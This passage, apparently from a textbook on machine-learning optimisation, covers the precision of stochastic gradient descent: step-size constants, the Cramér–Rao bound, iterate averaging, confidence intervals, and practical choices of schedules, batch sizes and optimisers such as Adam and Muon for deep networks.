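The convergence theorems guarantee that SGD eventually reaches the minimum. This section covers how far away it is likely to be after a finite number of examples. For the mean of a Gaussian, steps of 1/n give exactly the maximum likelihood estimate. For other losses, SGD can match the precision of maximum likelihood only in the limit of many examples, and only if the step sizes suit the curvature or we average the parameters over the run. The results below assume a smooth loss with one minimum and positive curvature there. Unless stated otherwise, each update uses a fresh example.

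### The constant in front of 1/n

Take a single parameter. Let h be the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum θ*, and let σ² be the variance of the stochastic gradient there. Near θ* the full gradient is about h(θ − θ*), so with steps of c/n the error follows

θₙ₊₁ − θ* = (1 − ch/n)(θₙ − θ*) − (c/n)εₙ

where the noise εₙ has mean zero and variance σ². Let vₙ be the average squared error over all possible runs. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

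vₙ₊₁ = (1 − ch/n)²vₙ + c²σ²/n²

The running mean has a squared error proportional to 1/n, so we try vₙ = V/n. The left side is then about V/n − V/n², and the right side is about V/n − 2chV/n² + c²σ²/n². They agree if

V = c²σ²/(2ch − 1)

This makes sense only if 2ch is greater than 1. If 2ch is less than 1, the starting error shrinks like 1/n^(ch), which is slower than 1/√n, so it eventually outweighs the noise.

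The best constant is c = 1/h, which gives V = σ²/h². *Open-Loop Control*, a textbook chapter on stochastic gradient methods, obtains the same formula from a central limit theorem, in which √n times the error approaches a Gaussian distribution.

Choosing c too large is much safer than choosing it too small. Using twice the best constant raises the variance by a third, and using ten times the best constant raises it about fivefold. But at 0.6 times the best constant the variance is 1.8 times as large, and below half the best constant SGD no longer converges at the 1/√n rate.

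For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the curvature in the log-odds w is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the best constant is about 4.8. With steps of 1/n, ch would be only 0.21. Cutting the starting error to a tenth would then take about 58,000 times as many tosses, compared with 100 times as many at a 1/√n rate.

Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, give a noiseless example that minimizes x²/10 from a starting point of 1 with step sizes of 1/n. The gradient is x/5, so the nth step multiplies x by 1 − 1/(5n). They report an error of more than 0.015 after a billion steps. The correct value is slightly lower, 0.0136, but convergence is still extremely slow. Step sizes of 5/n, the best choice for a curvature of 0.2, reach the minimum exactly in one step.

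No step-size constant works well for the loss x⁴, because its curvature at the minimum is zero. Starting from x = 1/6 with step size 1/n, x is still at least 0.037 after a billion steps.

### The Cramér–Rao bound

How good is a variance of σ²/(h²n)? Fisher's theory provides a standard to compare it with. Suppose the model is correct, so that θ* is the true parameter. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one example, called the score, averages to zero there. The Fisher information I is its variance or, with several parameters, its covariance matrix. The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimator T based on n independent examples satisfies

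Var(T) ≥ 1/(nI)

The proof uses the total score of the n examples, which has variance nI. Since T is unbiased, its average equals θ for every θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ shows that the covariance between T and the total score is 1. A squared covariance can't exceed the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(T) × nI.

For the coin's probability of heads, the information per toss is 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76. With 100 tosses, no unbiased estimator can have a standard deviation below 0.046, and the observed proportion of heads attains this bound exactly.

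SGD attains the bound in the limit because the variance of the score equals the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood, as differentiating the equation that sets the average score to zero shows. So σ² and h both equal I, and the best attainable V is σ²/h² = 1/I. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) gives regularity conditions under which the variance of the exact maximum likelihood estimate approaches the same value. With c = 1/h, one pass of SGD is therefore as precise as exact maximisation once n is large.

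That precision can be of little use in a small sample. Suppose 1% of people have some trait and we test 100 of them. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, we find nobody with the trait. The maximum likelihood estimate is then zero, and its expected loss on future people is infinite. The bound also allows biased estimators to do better. The James–Stein estimator pulls the estimated means towards a common point, and when there are at least three means, its expected total squared error is smaller than that of the maximum likelihood estimate.

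### Scaling steps by the inverse information

With many parameters, a single constant c usually can't suit every direction. Suppose the model is correct and the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. In the flat direction, c must be above 50, and the best value is 100. But at c = 100, the variance in the steep direction is about 50 times the lowest attainable.

We can fix this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. *Open-Loop Control* proves that no other fixed matrix gives a smaller limiting covariance. For a correct likelihood model H equals I, so the update becomes

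θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − (1/n) I⁻¹gₙ

Amari, who had proposed SGD for multilayer networks in 1967, reached the same direction in 1998 by changing how steepest descent measures the size of a step. Ordinary gradient descent uses the distance the parameters move, which depends on how we write the model. Amari instead used the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. For a small parameter change d, this divergence is about ½dᵀId, and the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given divergence is I⁻¹ times the negative gradient. Amari called I⁻¹ times the gradient the natural gradient.

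Suppose seven of ten tosses are heads and we start at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent moves the probability of heads to 0.58 if we use that probability as the parameter, but only to 0.505 if we use the log-odds. The natural gradient moves it to 0.52 in both cases. And if we process one toss at a time with steps of 1/n, multiplying the gradient by θ(1 − θ), the inverse information, turns the update into

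θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + (yₙ − θₙ₋₁)/n

which is the running proportion of heads.

In a large model this is impractical without approximations. A matrix for a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, and the ideal matrix depends on the unknown θ*.

### Averaging the iterates

David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak with Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, showed how to get the same limiting precision without knowing the curvature. They took steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n and reported the average of all the parameter values instead of the last one. Dippon and Renz (1997) extended this to the Kiefer–Wolfowitz procedure and noted that averaging removes the need to know a lower bound on the smallest curvature.

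The reason is easiest to see when the loss is exactly quadratic, the case that *Lectures on optimization* (2026) treats first. Use a constant step size α, so that each update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α(h(θₖ − θ*) + εₖ)

Adding up n updates cancels all the intermediate values of θ on the two sides. Dividing by αhn and rearranging gives

average of (θₖ − θ*) = (θ₀ − θₙ)/(αhn) − (1/h) × average of εₖ

The last term has variance σ²/(h²n), which is the lowest attainable. The term before it shrinks like 1/n, so it soon becomes negligible compared with a typical error of size 1/√n. The algorithm never uses h, but the last term contains a factor of 1/h because the pull towards θ* has to balance the accumulated noise.

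When a Gaussian mean is estimated with a constant step of 0.1, the variance of the latest estimate stays at about 5% of the variance of a single observation. Averaging the estimates over 10,000 steps reduces this to about 0.01%, the same as for the ordinary average of 10,000 observations.

If the loss isn't quadratic, a constant step leaves a bias, so the theorem uses steps that shrink like 1/n^γ, with γ between 1/2 and 1. At γ = 1, averaging can make the estimate worse. For example, the running mean, which uses steps of 1/n, is already the best estimate. Averaging the successive running means roughly doubles the variance, because they change so slowly that their errors are nearly the same and don't cancel.

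Averaging takes little extra computation and stores only one extra copy of the parameters. SGD still computes each gradient at the latest parameter values, so averaging doesn't affect the path SGD takes.

Averaging also helps when positive curvature isn't guaranteed. Nemirovski and colleagues consider any convex loss on a bounded region, where D is the largest distance from the starting point and M² bounds the mean squared length of the stochastic gradient. With N steps of constant size D/(M√N), the expected loss at the average of the iterates is within DM/√N of the minimum. A step size ten times too large or too small loosens this bound at most tenfold. But the bound shrinks like 1/√N, whereas well-chosen steps of c/n on a smooth, strongly convex loss reduce the excess loss like 1/N. Bach and Moulines also recommended slowly shrinking steps with averaging, based on bounds that hold after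 any finite number of steps.

### The sandwich covariance

With several parameters, the averaging theorem states that √n times the error of the average approaches a Gaussian distribution with covariance

H⁻¹SH⁻¹

where S is the covariance of the gradient for one example at θ*. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correct, H and S both equal I, so the sandwich becomes I⁻¹II⁻¹ = I⁻¹, the Cramér–Rao bound.

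When the model is wrong, θ* is the pseudo-true parameter, and H and S generally differ. The sandwich formula corrects for this difference, and it gave the standard error of 0.058 for the exponential distribution fitted to evenly spread data. In that example, the curvature at the minimum is 1, but the gradient for one example is x − 1, which has variance 1/3. The sandwich is therefore 1/3, whereas the usual formula gives 1. SGD's average has the smaller variance whichever formula is used, but a confidence interval should be computed with the sandwich formula.

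The precision also depends on whether each example is fresh. One pass through n examples gives a covariance of about H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n around θ*. If SGD instead draws k times with replacement from those n examples, it converges to the estimate for that data set, and minibatch sampling adds roughly H⁻¹SH⁻¹/k to the covariance. So n random draws give about twice the variance of a single pass, and 10n draws give about 10% more than a single pass.

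### Confidence intervals from one run

To turn the theorem into a confidence interval, we need an estimate of the sandwich, but computing and inverting H would give up much of SGD's advantage. Singh and Shukla (2026), in *Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, instead divide the run into m consecutive batches of equal length and average the parameters within each. They use the spread of these m averages to estimate the standard error of the overall average. For one parameter, the error of the overall average divided by this estimated standard error approaches Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten batches, a 95% interval extends 2.26 estimated standard errors on each side of the overall average.

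An earlier method by Zhu and Dong inverted the covariance matrix of the batch averages, which is possible only with more batches than parameters. Singh and Shukla use only the variance of each parameter, so two batches are enough in principle, though the intervals would be very wide. If we make separate 95% intervals for 50 parameters, two or three will miss the true value on average. Singh and Shukla therefore widen the intervals so that the 95% applies to all of them together, using simulated draws that reproduce the estimated correlations between parameters. This worked in simulated linear regressions with half as many batches as parameters. The largest regression had 50 parameters. The theory requires curvature above a positive constant everywhere, and they leave deep networks to future work.

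Another approach is the bootstrap, which runs several randomly perturbed copies of SGD alongside the original and measures their spread. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proposes a modified interval that is valid without a very large number of copies.

How many steps does it take before such intervals can be trusted? Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a discouraging answer. With steps like 1/n^γ, the largest error in the probabilities computed from the Gaussian limit is of order

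1/n^(γ − 1/2) + 1/n^(1 − γ)

Earlier work had proved that it is no larger than this, and Belomestny and colleagues constructed a smooth, strongly convex loss of one parameter on which it is also no smaller. The best choice is γ = 3/4, which makes both terms 1/n^(1/4). An interval's width shrinks like 1/√n, but making its stated confidence level ten times more accurate can take 10,000 times as many steps.

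A larger γ makes the steps smaller, which reduces the bias of the average but slows the convergence of its variance. The bias arises because the curvature varies, from 0.5 to 1.5 in the example. Noise pushes θ to both sides of the minimum, but the pull back is weaker on the flatter side, so the average ends up displaced in that direction. Smaller steps also make successive values of θ more alike, so the variance of the average takes longer to approach its limit. At γ = 3/4, it exceeds that limit by a fraction of about 2/n^(1/4), which is still 2% after 100 million steps.

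All this assumes that we know the limiting variance. Estimating it from the path of SGD alone is harder, because θ's movements give less information about the curvature as it settles near the minimum. Getting both the Gaussian approximation and the variance estimate within ε, across all the losses considered, takes at least on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps, so a tenfold improvement can take a million times as many. This bound doesn't limit every kind of confidence interval, because the argument about the variance doesn't apply to methods that also use the data or the second derivatives, and an interval can have accurate coverage even when its variance estimate is poor.

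### Many parameters and constant steps

The classical theorem fixes the number of parameters d and lets n grow, but a large network may have more parameters than examples. *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-squares SGD* (2025) lets both d and n grow when estimating a fixed weighted combination of the parameters in least-squares regression. Its result requires more than roughly d^(1+δ) steps for some positive δ, so a model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion steps.

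*Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues, 2025) studies constant step sizes, which are closer to practice. It proves that if two copies of SGD start from different points and use the same sequence of examples, the distance between them shrinks exponentially fast. The parameters therefore settle into a fixed distribution around the minimum. The typical width of this distribution, called the noise floor, is proportional to √α, where α is the step size.

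Their results also cover the largest error in any single parameter, which an average over millions of parameters can hide. This requires a step size below a limit that falls as the logarithm of d, the number of parameters, rises. With a billion parameters, the limit is one-eleventh of the limit for ordinary distance if the other constants stay the same, but they can also grow with d. The results assume a version of strong convexity.

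Averaging removes the fluctuations but not the bias, which is proportional to the step size α. Avetisyan and colleagues describe a way to correct the bias, which is to run SGD with step sizes α and 2α and subtract the second average from twice the first. If the two averages are off by about bα and 2bα, the error in the result is 2bα − 2bα = 0, to a first approximation.

### Averaging the weights of a network

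People who train networks also average weights, though rarely over the whole run. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026) describes the common variants. Tail averaging uses only the last m steps, since early weights are far from any good solution. An exponential moving average multiplies the stored average by β at each step and adds 1 − β times the latest weights. With β = 0.999, the last 1,000 steps make up about 63% of the result. Stochastic weight averaging collects weights at intervals while the step size stays constant or rises and falls in cycles. Lakshmanan reports that it often finds wider, flatter regions of the loss and gives better results on new data.

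The averaging theorem doesn't explain these gains, because it concerns the distance to a single minimum and a network has many. For the two-weight coin, averaging the two minima with a = b gives the saddle at zero. Even when two minima lie on one connected curve of minima, averaging them can raise the loss. The weights (0.5, 1.69) and (1.69, 0.5) both give the best attainable loss, 0.611, but their average, (1.10, 1.10), gives 0.624. The loss is also flat in one direction at each of these minima, so H has no inverse and the sandwich formula doesn't apply.

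Averages taken late in a single run are less prone to this problem because the weights usually lie close together. Held-out data can show whether the average is better than the last set of weights, but the theorem does not predict the size of any improvement.

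## Choosing step sizes, batches and optimisers for deep networks

The precision results assume a single minimum and, in most cases, infinitely many steps. In practice, a deep network's loss has many minima and training runs for a limited number of steps. Practitioners choose the step sizes, the batch size and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) largely by experiment. Some of these choices follow the classical theory closely, while others break its assumptions.

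### The noise floor

Suppose we estimate a Gaussian mean with a constant step size α and a fresh observation at each update. The new error is 1 − α times the old error plus α times the noise in the observation. If an observation has variance σ² and the estimate has variance v, then

new v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ²

The variance stops changing when both sides are equal, which happens at

v = ασ²/(2 − α)

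This noise floor is σ²/3 at α = 0.5 and σ²/19 at α = 0.1. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by v/2, so lowering the step size from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the excess about six times smaller. Each step at α = 0.1 closes 19% of the gap to the new floor, so ten steps close 88% of it, which looks like a sudden drop on a plot of thousands of steps.

Using small steps from the start makes progress slow in directions with low curvature. In a direction with curvature h, each step of size α multiplies the average error by 1 − αh. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. After 1,000 steps, α = 0.1 leaves 37% of the starting error in the flat direction, while α = 0.5 leaves only 0.7%. But with the larger step size, noise in the steep direction keeps the loss high, so it makes sense to take large steps for most of the run and small ones at the end.

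### Schedules

A schedule fixes the step size for every update in advance. Most begin with a warm-up, in which the step size rises in a straight line from near zero to a peak. The cosine schedule then lowers it along half a cosine wave. With a peak of α and T steps after the warm-up,

αₜ = ½α(1 + cos(πt/T))

Some people stop the cosine decay at a tenth of the peak step size. Others hold the step size constant for most of the run and then lower it to zero. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) starts this decay after 80% of the steps. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) lowers the step size linearly to zero, starting at the end of the warm-up.

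The Robbins–Monro conditions don't help us choose between these step-size schedules, because they don't restrict a finite run. After any of the schedules ends, we could continue with steps of 1/n, and the infinite sequence would satisfy both conditions.

A bound for a fixed number of steps is more useful. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, took such a bound for SGD on convex losses and applied it to schedules that people use for language models. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the minimum and G a bound on the typical size of the stochastic gradient. With a constant step size, chosen as well as possible, the expected excess loss at the last step is at most

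(DG/√T) × √(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1))

For 100,000 steps, this is about 3.6 DG/√T. The same method gives about 2.2 DG/√T if the step size falls to zero over the last fifth of the run, and 2.0 DG/√T if it falls linearly to zero over the whole run. The decay removes a factor that would otherwise grow with the length of the run.

When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound over training, its shape closely matched the validation loss of a language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop at the end. The bound also implies that the best peak step size shrinks like 1/√T and is about twice as large for the cosine schedule as for constant-then-decay. Experiments had already shown both patterns.

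They then used the theory to choose step sizes. They had tuned a constant-then-decay schedule for 50,000 steps and wanted to train for 100,000. Based on the theory, they cut the step size to 0.525 of its value for the additional constant phase. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 6% more training. The theory also implied that a straight-line schedule needs about twice the peak step size of a schedule that decays over the last fifth of training, and tests on a 124-million-parameter model were consistent with this.

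It's strange that this works so well, because the bound is for plain SGD on a convex loss, while Schaipp and colleagues trained non-convex networks with AdamW, a different optimiser described below. They say they can't explain the match. But they found that the sudden drop is clearest in the bound when the gradients don't shrink to zero, which fits the noise-floor explanation.

Another argument for a final decay does not assume convexity. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* proves that near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, steps proportional to 1/nᵖ make the mean squared error shrink like 1/nᵖ, and recommends a cool-down phase for this reason.

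### How large a batch is worth using

If the gradient for one example has covariance Σ, the average over B independent examples has covariance Σ/B. This lowers the noise floor for the Gaussian mean to ασ²/(B(2 − α)), but each step uses B times as much data.

To see when that is worthwhile, let G be the full gradient and let tr Σ be the total variance of one example's gradient, added up over the parameters. Suppose the curvature is h in every direction. A step of size α then lowers the loss on average by

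α‖G‖² − ½α²h(‖G‖² + tr Σ/B)

With the best α, this equals

(‖G‖²/2h) × 1/(1 + S/B), where S = tr Σ/‖G‖²

S is the gradient noise scale. A step with a batch of size S makes half as much progress as a step with the noiseless gradient. A step with a batch of size S/10 makes 1/11 as much, so ten such steps make about 91% of the progress of one noiseless step, using the same amount of data as one batch of size S. Smaller batches therefore use data more efficiently but need more sequential steps.

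For the coin that landed heads in seven of ten tosses, the noise scale is 0.21/(θ − 0.7)². It is about 5 tosses at θ = 0.5 and 84 at θ = 0.65. The gradient shrinks near the minimum but the noise doesn't, so larger batches become more useful as training goes on.

Measuring the noise scale takes little computation when many processors share a batch. A gradient from B examples has an expected squared length of ‖G‖² + tr Σ/B, so the squared lengths of one processor's gradient and of the average over all processors give two equations for the unknowns ‖G‖² and tr Σ. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in 433 training runs, with models of 11 million to 1 billion parameters. The noise scale reached about a million tokens for language models and tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, but only hundreds of images for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually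 removing noise. Small and large models had similar noise scales at the same loss, so measurements on small models can help with planning large runs.

People mainly use the noise scale to estimate the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches waste too much data. Aach and colleagues defined this as the batch size at which training needs 20% more data to reach the same loss. The noise scale underestimated it for language and diffusion models and overestimated it for classifiers. One likely reason is the assumption that curvature is equal in all directions. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how trained networks typically have a few directions of very high curvature and a great many with almost none.

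Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved copies of the language models OLMo 1B and 7B from different points in training, trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller ones. The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower.

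Aach and colleagues found a much smaller gap, and note that Merrill and colleagues used a more lenient criterion, which requires only that the loss recover. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that the original theory's relation between data and steps does not hold under constant-then-decay schedules. I therefore would not treat the noise scale as a precise target.

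 For language models, it is better evidence that the batch can grow than of how large it can get.

The critical batch size grows during training, so one can start with a small batch and enlarge it later. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1B model this way, using 43% fewer steps than the original run and reaching a slightly lower loss.

Averaging over a batch keeps the gradient unbiased, but the classical proofs usually assume that its variance stays below a fixed bound as well. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) tested this assumption by moving the weights of language models at random, without training, and found that the gradient noise grows with distance from the starting weights. The Robbins–Siegmund argument can handle this if the variance grows no faster than the squared distance, because the growth factor Aₖ can then include the extra noise.

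### Shuffling instead of drawing at random

Most training programs shuffle the data and then go through it in order. In a single pass over independent examples, each gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, but in later passes the next gradient is biased given the past, as it was for the ten tosses.

This bias often helps, because the errors within a pass partly cancel. Suppose we estimate the mean of ten stored numbers with variance σ², using a constant step size of 0.1. Drawing the numbers at random with replacement gives the usual noise floor of σ²/19. If we instead reshuffle before every pass, each number enters exactly once per pass and only the order is random, so the variance at the end of a pass is about σ²/207, roughly eleven times lower.

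The order has to be random. If the numbers are seven ones followed by three zeros and we never shuffle them, the estimate at the end of each pass settles at 0.584 instead of 0.7.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to the current one:

mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αmₜ

With a momentum coefficient of μ = 0.9, a gradient that stays the same builds up to ten times its size, while one that alternates in sign shrinks to about half. Momentum therefore speeds up progress in flat directions and damps oscillation in steep ones. With small steps, it behaves much like plain SGD with a step size of α/(1 − μ) and has similar noise, so it offers little advantage when noise is the main problem.

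Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, also adapts the step to each parameter. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient.

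At the first update, m̂ is the gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value. Every parameter therefore moves by almost exactly α, even if its gradient is tiny and mostly noise. This is one reason to warm up the step size.

Adam's division by √v resembles the natural gradient, but a natural gradient that ignored correlations between parameters would divide by v. This is because, for a correct model at the true parameter, the average squared gradient of a parameter is its Fisher information.

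### A convex problem on which Adam fails

The classical theory requires the update to point along the full gradient on average. Adam divides each gradient by a number that depends on that same gradient, so its average update can point the wrong way. Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed in 2018 that this can happen even with linear losses.

In a small version of their example, x must stay between −1 and 1, and the gradients repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. The average gradient is 1/3, so the average loss is lowest at x = −1. SGD lowers x by α every three steps until x reaches −1.

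With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once the pattern settles, Adam divides the gradient of 3 by 2.86, and the two gradients of −1 by 1.31 and 1.04. The three moves are −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α, so x rises by 0.68α per cycle and ends up near +1, the worst point in the interval. Neither shrinking the steps nor drawing the gradients in random order helps.

Practitioners use a β₂ much closer to 1, which prevents the failure in this example because v then hardly changes within a cycle. But for any fixed β₂, Reddi and colleagues could construct an example where Adam fails by making the large gradients rarer and larger. They proposed keeping the denominator from decreasing. Convergence theorems for standard Adam need extra conditions that rule out such cases.

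### Muon and the optimisers of current models

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers, while Muon, a newer optimiser, uses its structure as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space in different perpendicular directions. Muon sets all the singular values of the momentum matrix to approximately 1 and uses the result as the update.

Suppose the gradient for a 2 × 2 weight matrix is always

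(5.05, 4.95)

(4.95, 5.05)

Its singular values are 10 and 0.1. Adam's update would have the same size in every entry, which gives singular values of 2 and 0, so the weaker direction disappears. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which gives both directions equal weight.

Computing singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications. *DeepSeek-V4* uses ten rounds. Each of the first eight changes a singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which more than triples small values. The last two use 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which turns 0.9 into 1.002.

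DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon for most of its weights and AdamW for the rest, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the output layer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaces AdamW for the embeddings and output layer with a method that needs less memory, and keeps AdamW only for small components such as biases and scaling factors.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), by Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters. SOAP rotates each gradient matrix before applying an Adam-like update. The difference mattered most with very large batches, where AdamW got worse but Muon and SOAP still trained well with up to 100 million tokens per batch.

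The ranking of optimisers depends on the batch size. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained small language models on 1.7 billion tokens and retuned five optimisers at every batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million it came third, and its loss was 0.021 higher than with Shampoo, the method it builds on.

Dang and colleagues explain such reversals using a quadratic loss. Newton's method progresses quickly in flat directions but also amplifies the noise there. They prove that on some two-dimensional problems, SGD performs better with a batch of one and Newton's method performs better with one huge batch, even when each uses its best step size and momentum.

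### Plain SGD for language models

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that the speed at which plain SGD trains language models depends heavily on the batch size. Many researchers had concluded that SGD trains these models very slowly. The paper compared SGD with Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a version of Adam that uses less memory) on a 30-million-parameter model, with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. All four did best with the smallest batches, where their losses were similar, and the gap between them widened as the batch grew.

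On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with one sequence per update and no momentum matched AdamW with 512 sequences per update. This comparison favours SGD somewhat, because four learning rates were tried for SGD, while AdamW used standard settings. On a model with 124 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned for every optimiser, SGD did slightly worse.

They also found a reason why Adam had done badly with small batches in earlier studies. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight in the average v halves every 13.5 steps, which is about 6,900 sequences with a batch of 512 but fewer than 14 with a batch of one. To keep the half-life the same in tokens, a batch of one needs β₂ = 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. Small batches worked well with this change.

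SGD is still not the obvious choice for the largest models. Tiny batches leave most of a large cluster idle, so Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully used, which can be many millions of tokens on a large cluster. Muon and SOAP do best at those batch sizes.

### Changing the step size with the batch

The linear scaling rule is to multiply the step size α by the same factor as the batch size B. For plain SGD with small steps, the noise floor is proportional to α/B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Progress per example also stays the same, since half as many steps each go twice as far.

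Adam needs a smaller change to α. When noise dominates the gradient, √v is proportional to 1/√B, so Adam's average move already grows in proportion to √B. Scaling α by √B as well keeps the progress per example constant.

The evidence for this square-root rule is mixed. Aach and colleagues found that quadrupling the batch and doubling the learning rate gave nearly identical noise-scale curves in some language and diffusion runs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that square-root scaling left visible bends in the loss curve of a run whose batch grew from 1 million to 24 million tokens in six stages. In other runs, an exponent of 0.53 worked better than 0.5. But Marek and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 1 to 1,024 sequences needed a learning rate only about 3 times as large, whereas the rule gives 32 times.

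Dang and colleagues tested 216 scaling rules for language models trained mainly with Muon. The best rule overall kept the learning rates unchanged and increased the weight decay. For image classification, the best of 648 rules used square-root scaling. Their explanation is that the right exponent varies between directions in the same network, from 1/2 where noise dominates to 1 where the gradient dominates.

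In an experiment that supports this, making the batch 16 times larger partway through training and applying the square-root rule raised the loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in the 768 directions of highest curvature, out of about 85 million, removed 35% to 59.5% of the increase for most starting points. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the increase by at most 3%. If no single exponent suits every direction, there is little alternative to retuning the step size at the new batch size.

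### The edge of stability

High curvature limits the step size even without noise. In a direction where the curvature h is greater than 2/α, the factor 1 − αh is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows with every step. Convergence proofs usually avoid this by assuming smoothness, meaning that the curvature never exceeds some constant L, and requiring α to be below 2/L. Every full-gradient step then lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero.

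Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on the full gradient typically violate this requirement. The highest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/α, then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability. A smaller step size does not necessarily prevent it, because the curvature can then rise further. The limit is 200 when α = 0.01 and 2,000 when α = 0.001.

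Training can still converge when the curvature starts above the limit, as the two-weight coin shows. At its minima, where ab ≈ 0.85, the highest curvature is 0.21(a² + b²), which has no upper bound, so no constant L works for all weights. With α = 4, the limit is 0.5. At a = 0.52 and b = 1.69, the loss is almost at its minimum of 0.611, but the curvature is about 0.66. Gradient descent from this point begins to swing back and forth across the curve of minima, and the loss climbs to about 0.65. After a dozen steps the swings shrink, and the weights settle near a = 0.73 and b = 1.16, where the curvature is 0.39.

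The swings lower the curvature. If s is the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − α²s². Larger swings mean a larger s, which brings the two weights closer in size, and the curvature is lowest when they are equal. In real networks, training also keeps pushing the curvature up, so it stays near the limit instead of settling below it.

Momentum raises the limit to 2(1 + μ)/α, or 3.8/α for μ = 0.9. With small minibatches, the highest curvature usually levels off below 2/α.

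### Reading a training run

When the loss stops falling, it may have reached the noise floor, the step size may be too large, the gradient may be vanishing in the early layers, or training may have reached a plateau where the full gradient is close to zero. The loss curve can look the same in all four cases.

When the loss stops falling, the most useful test is to save a copy of the weights and continue training from it with a step size ten times smaller. If the loss then drops, either noise or an excessive step size was keeping it high. Training a second copy with the original step size and a batch ten times larger shows which, because a larger batch reduces noise but doesn't stop an oscillation caused by high curvature. If neither change helps, the next thing to check is the gradient in each layer, averaged over a large batch.

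| Cause | Smaller step | Larger batch, same step | Gradient over a large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | Quick drop, then flat | Similar drop | Small compared with the noise |
| Step too large | Drop, and the oscillation stops | Little change | Large, often reversing between steps |
| Vanishing gradient | No drop | No drop | Near zero in early layers only |
| True plateau | No drop | No drop | Near zero in all layers |

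With Adam, checking the gradients is more reliable than checking the updates, because dividing by √v can make the updates in the early layers look normal even when their gradients are a million times smaller than those in later layers.

Lowering the step size reduces the loss in almost any noisy run, so a drop doesn't mean that the whole run should have used smaller steps. The lower step size makes progress in the flat directions about ten times slower. The second copy also needs time to settle, because Merrill and colleagues expect the loss to jump briefly after any change in batch size while the optimiser's running averages adjust.

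Rounding errors can produce several of these patterns too. In the attention failures, for example, training stayed stable even though most of the query gradient was wrong. Recomputing the gradient in higher precision, on inputs from the stalled run, would reveal such errors.

If the gradient really is near zero in every layer, a direction of negative curvature means that the weights are near a saddle or a maximum, and a small move in that direction lowers the loss. If there is no such direction, the weights may be near a minimum, but these tests cannot show whether a lower one exists elsewhere.

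## What is proved about convergence in non-convex networks

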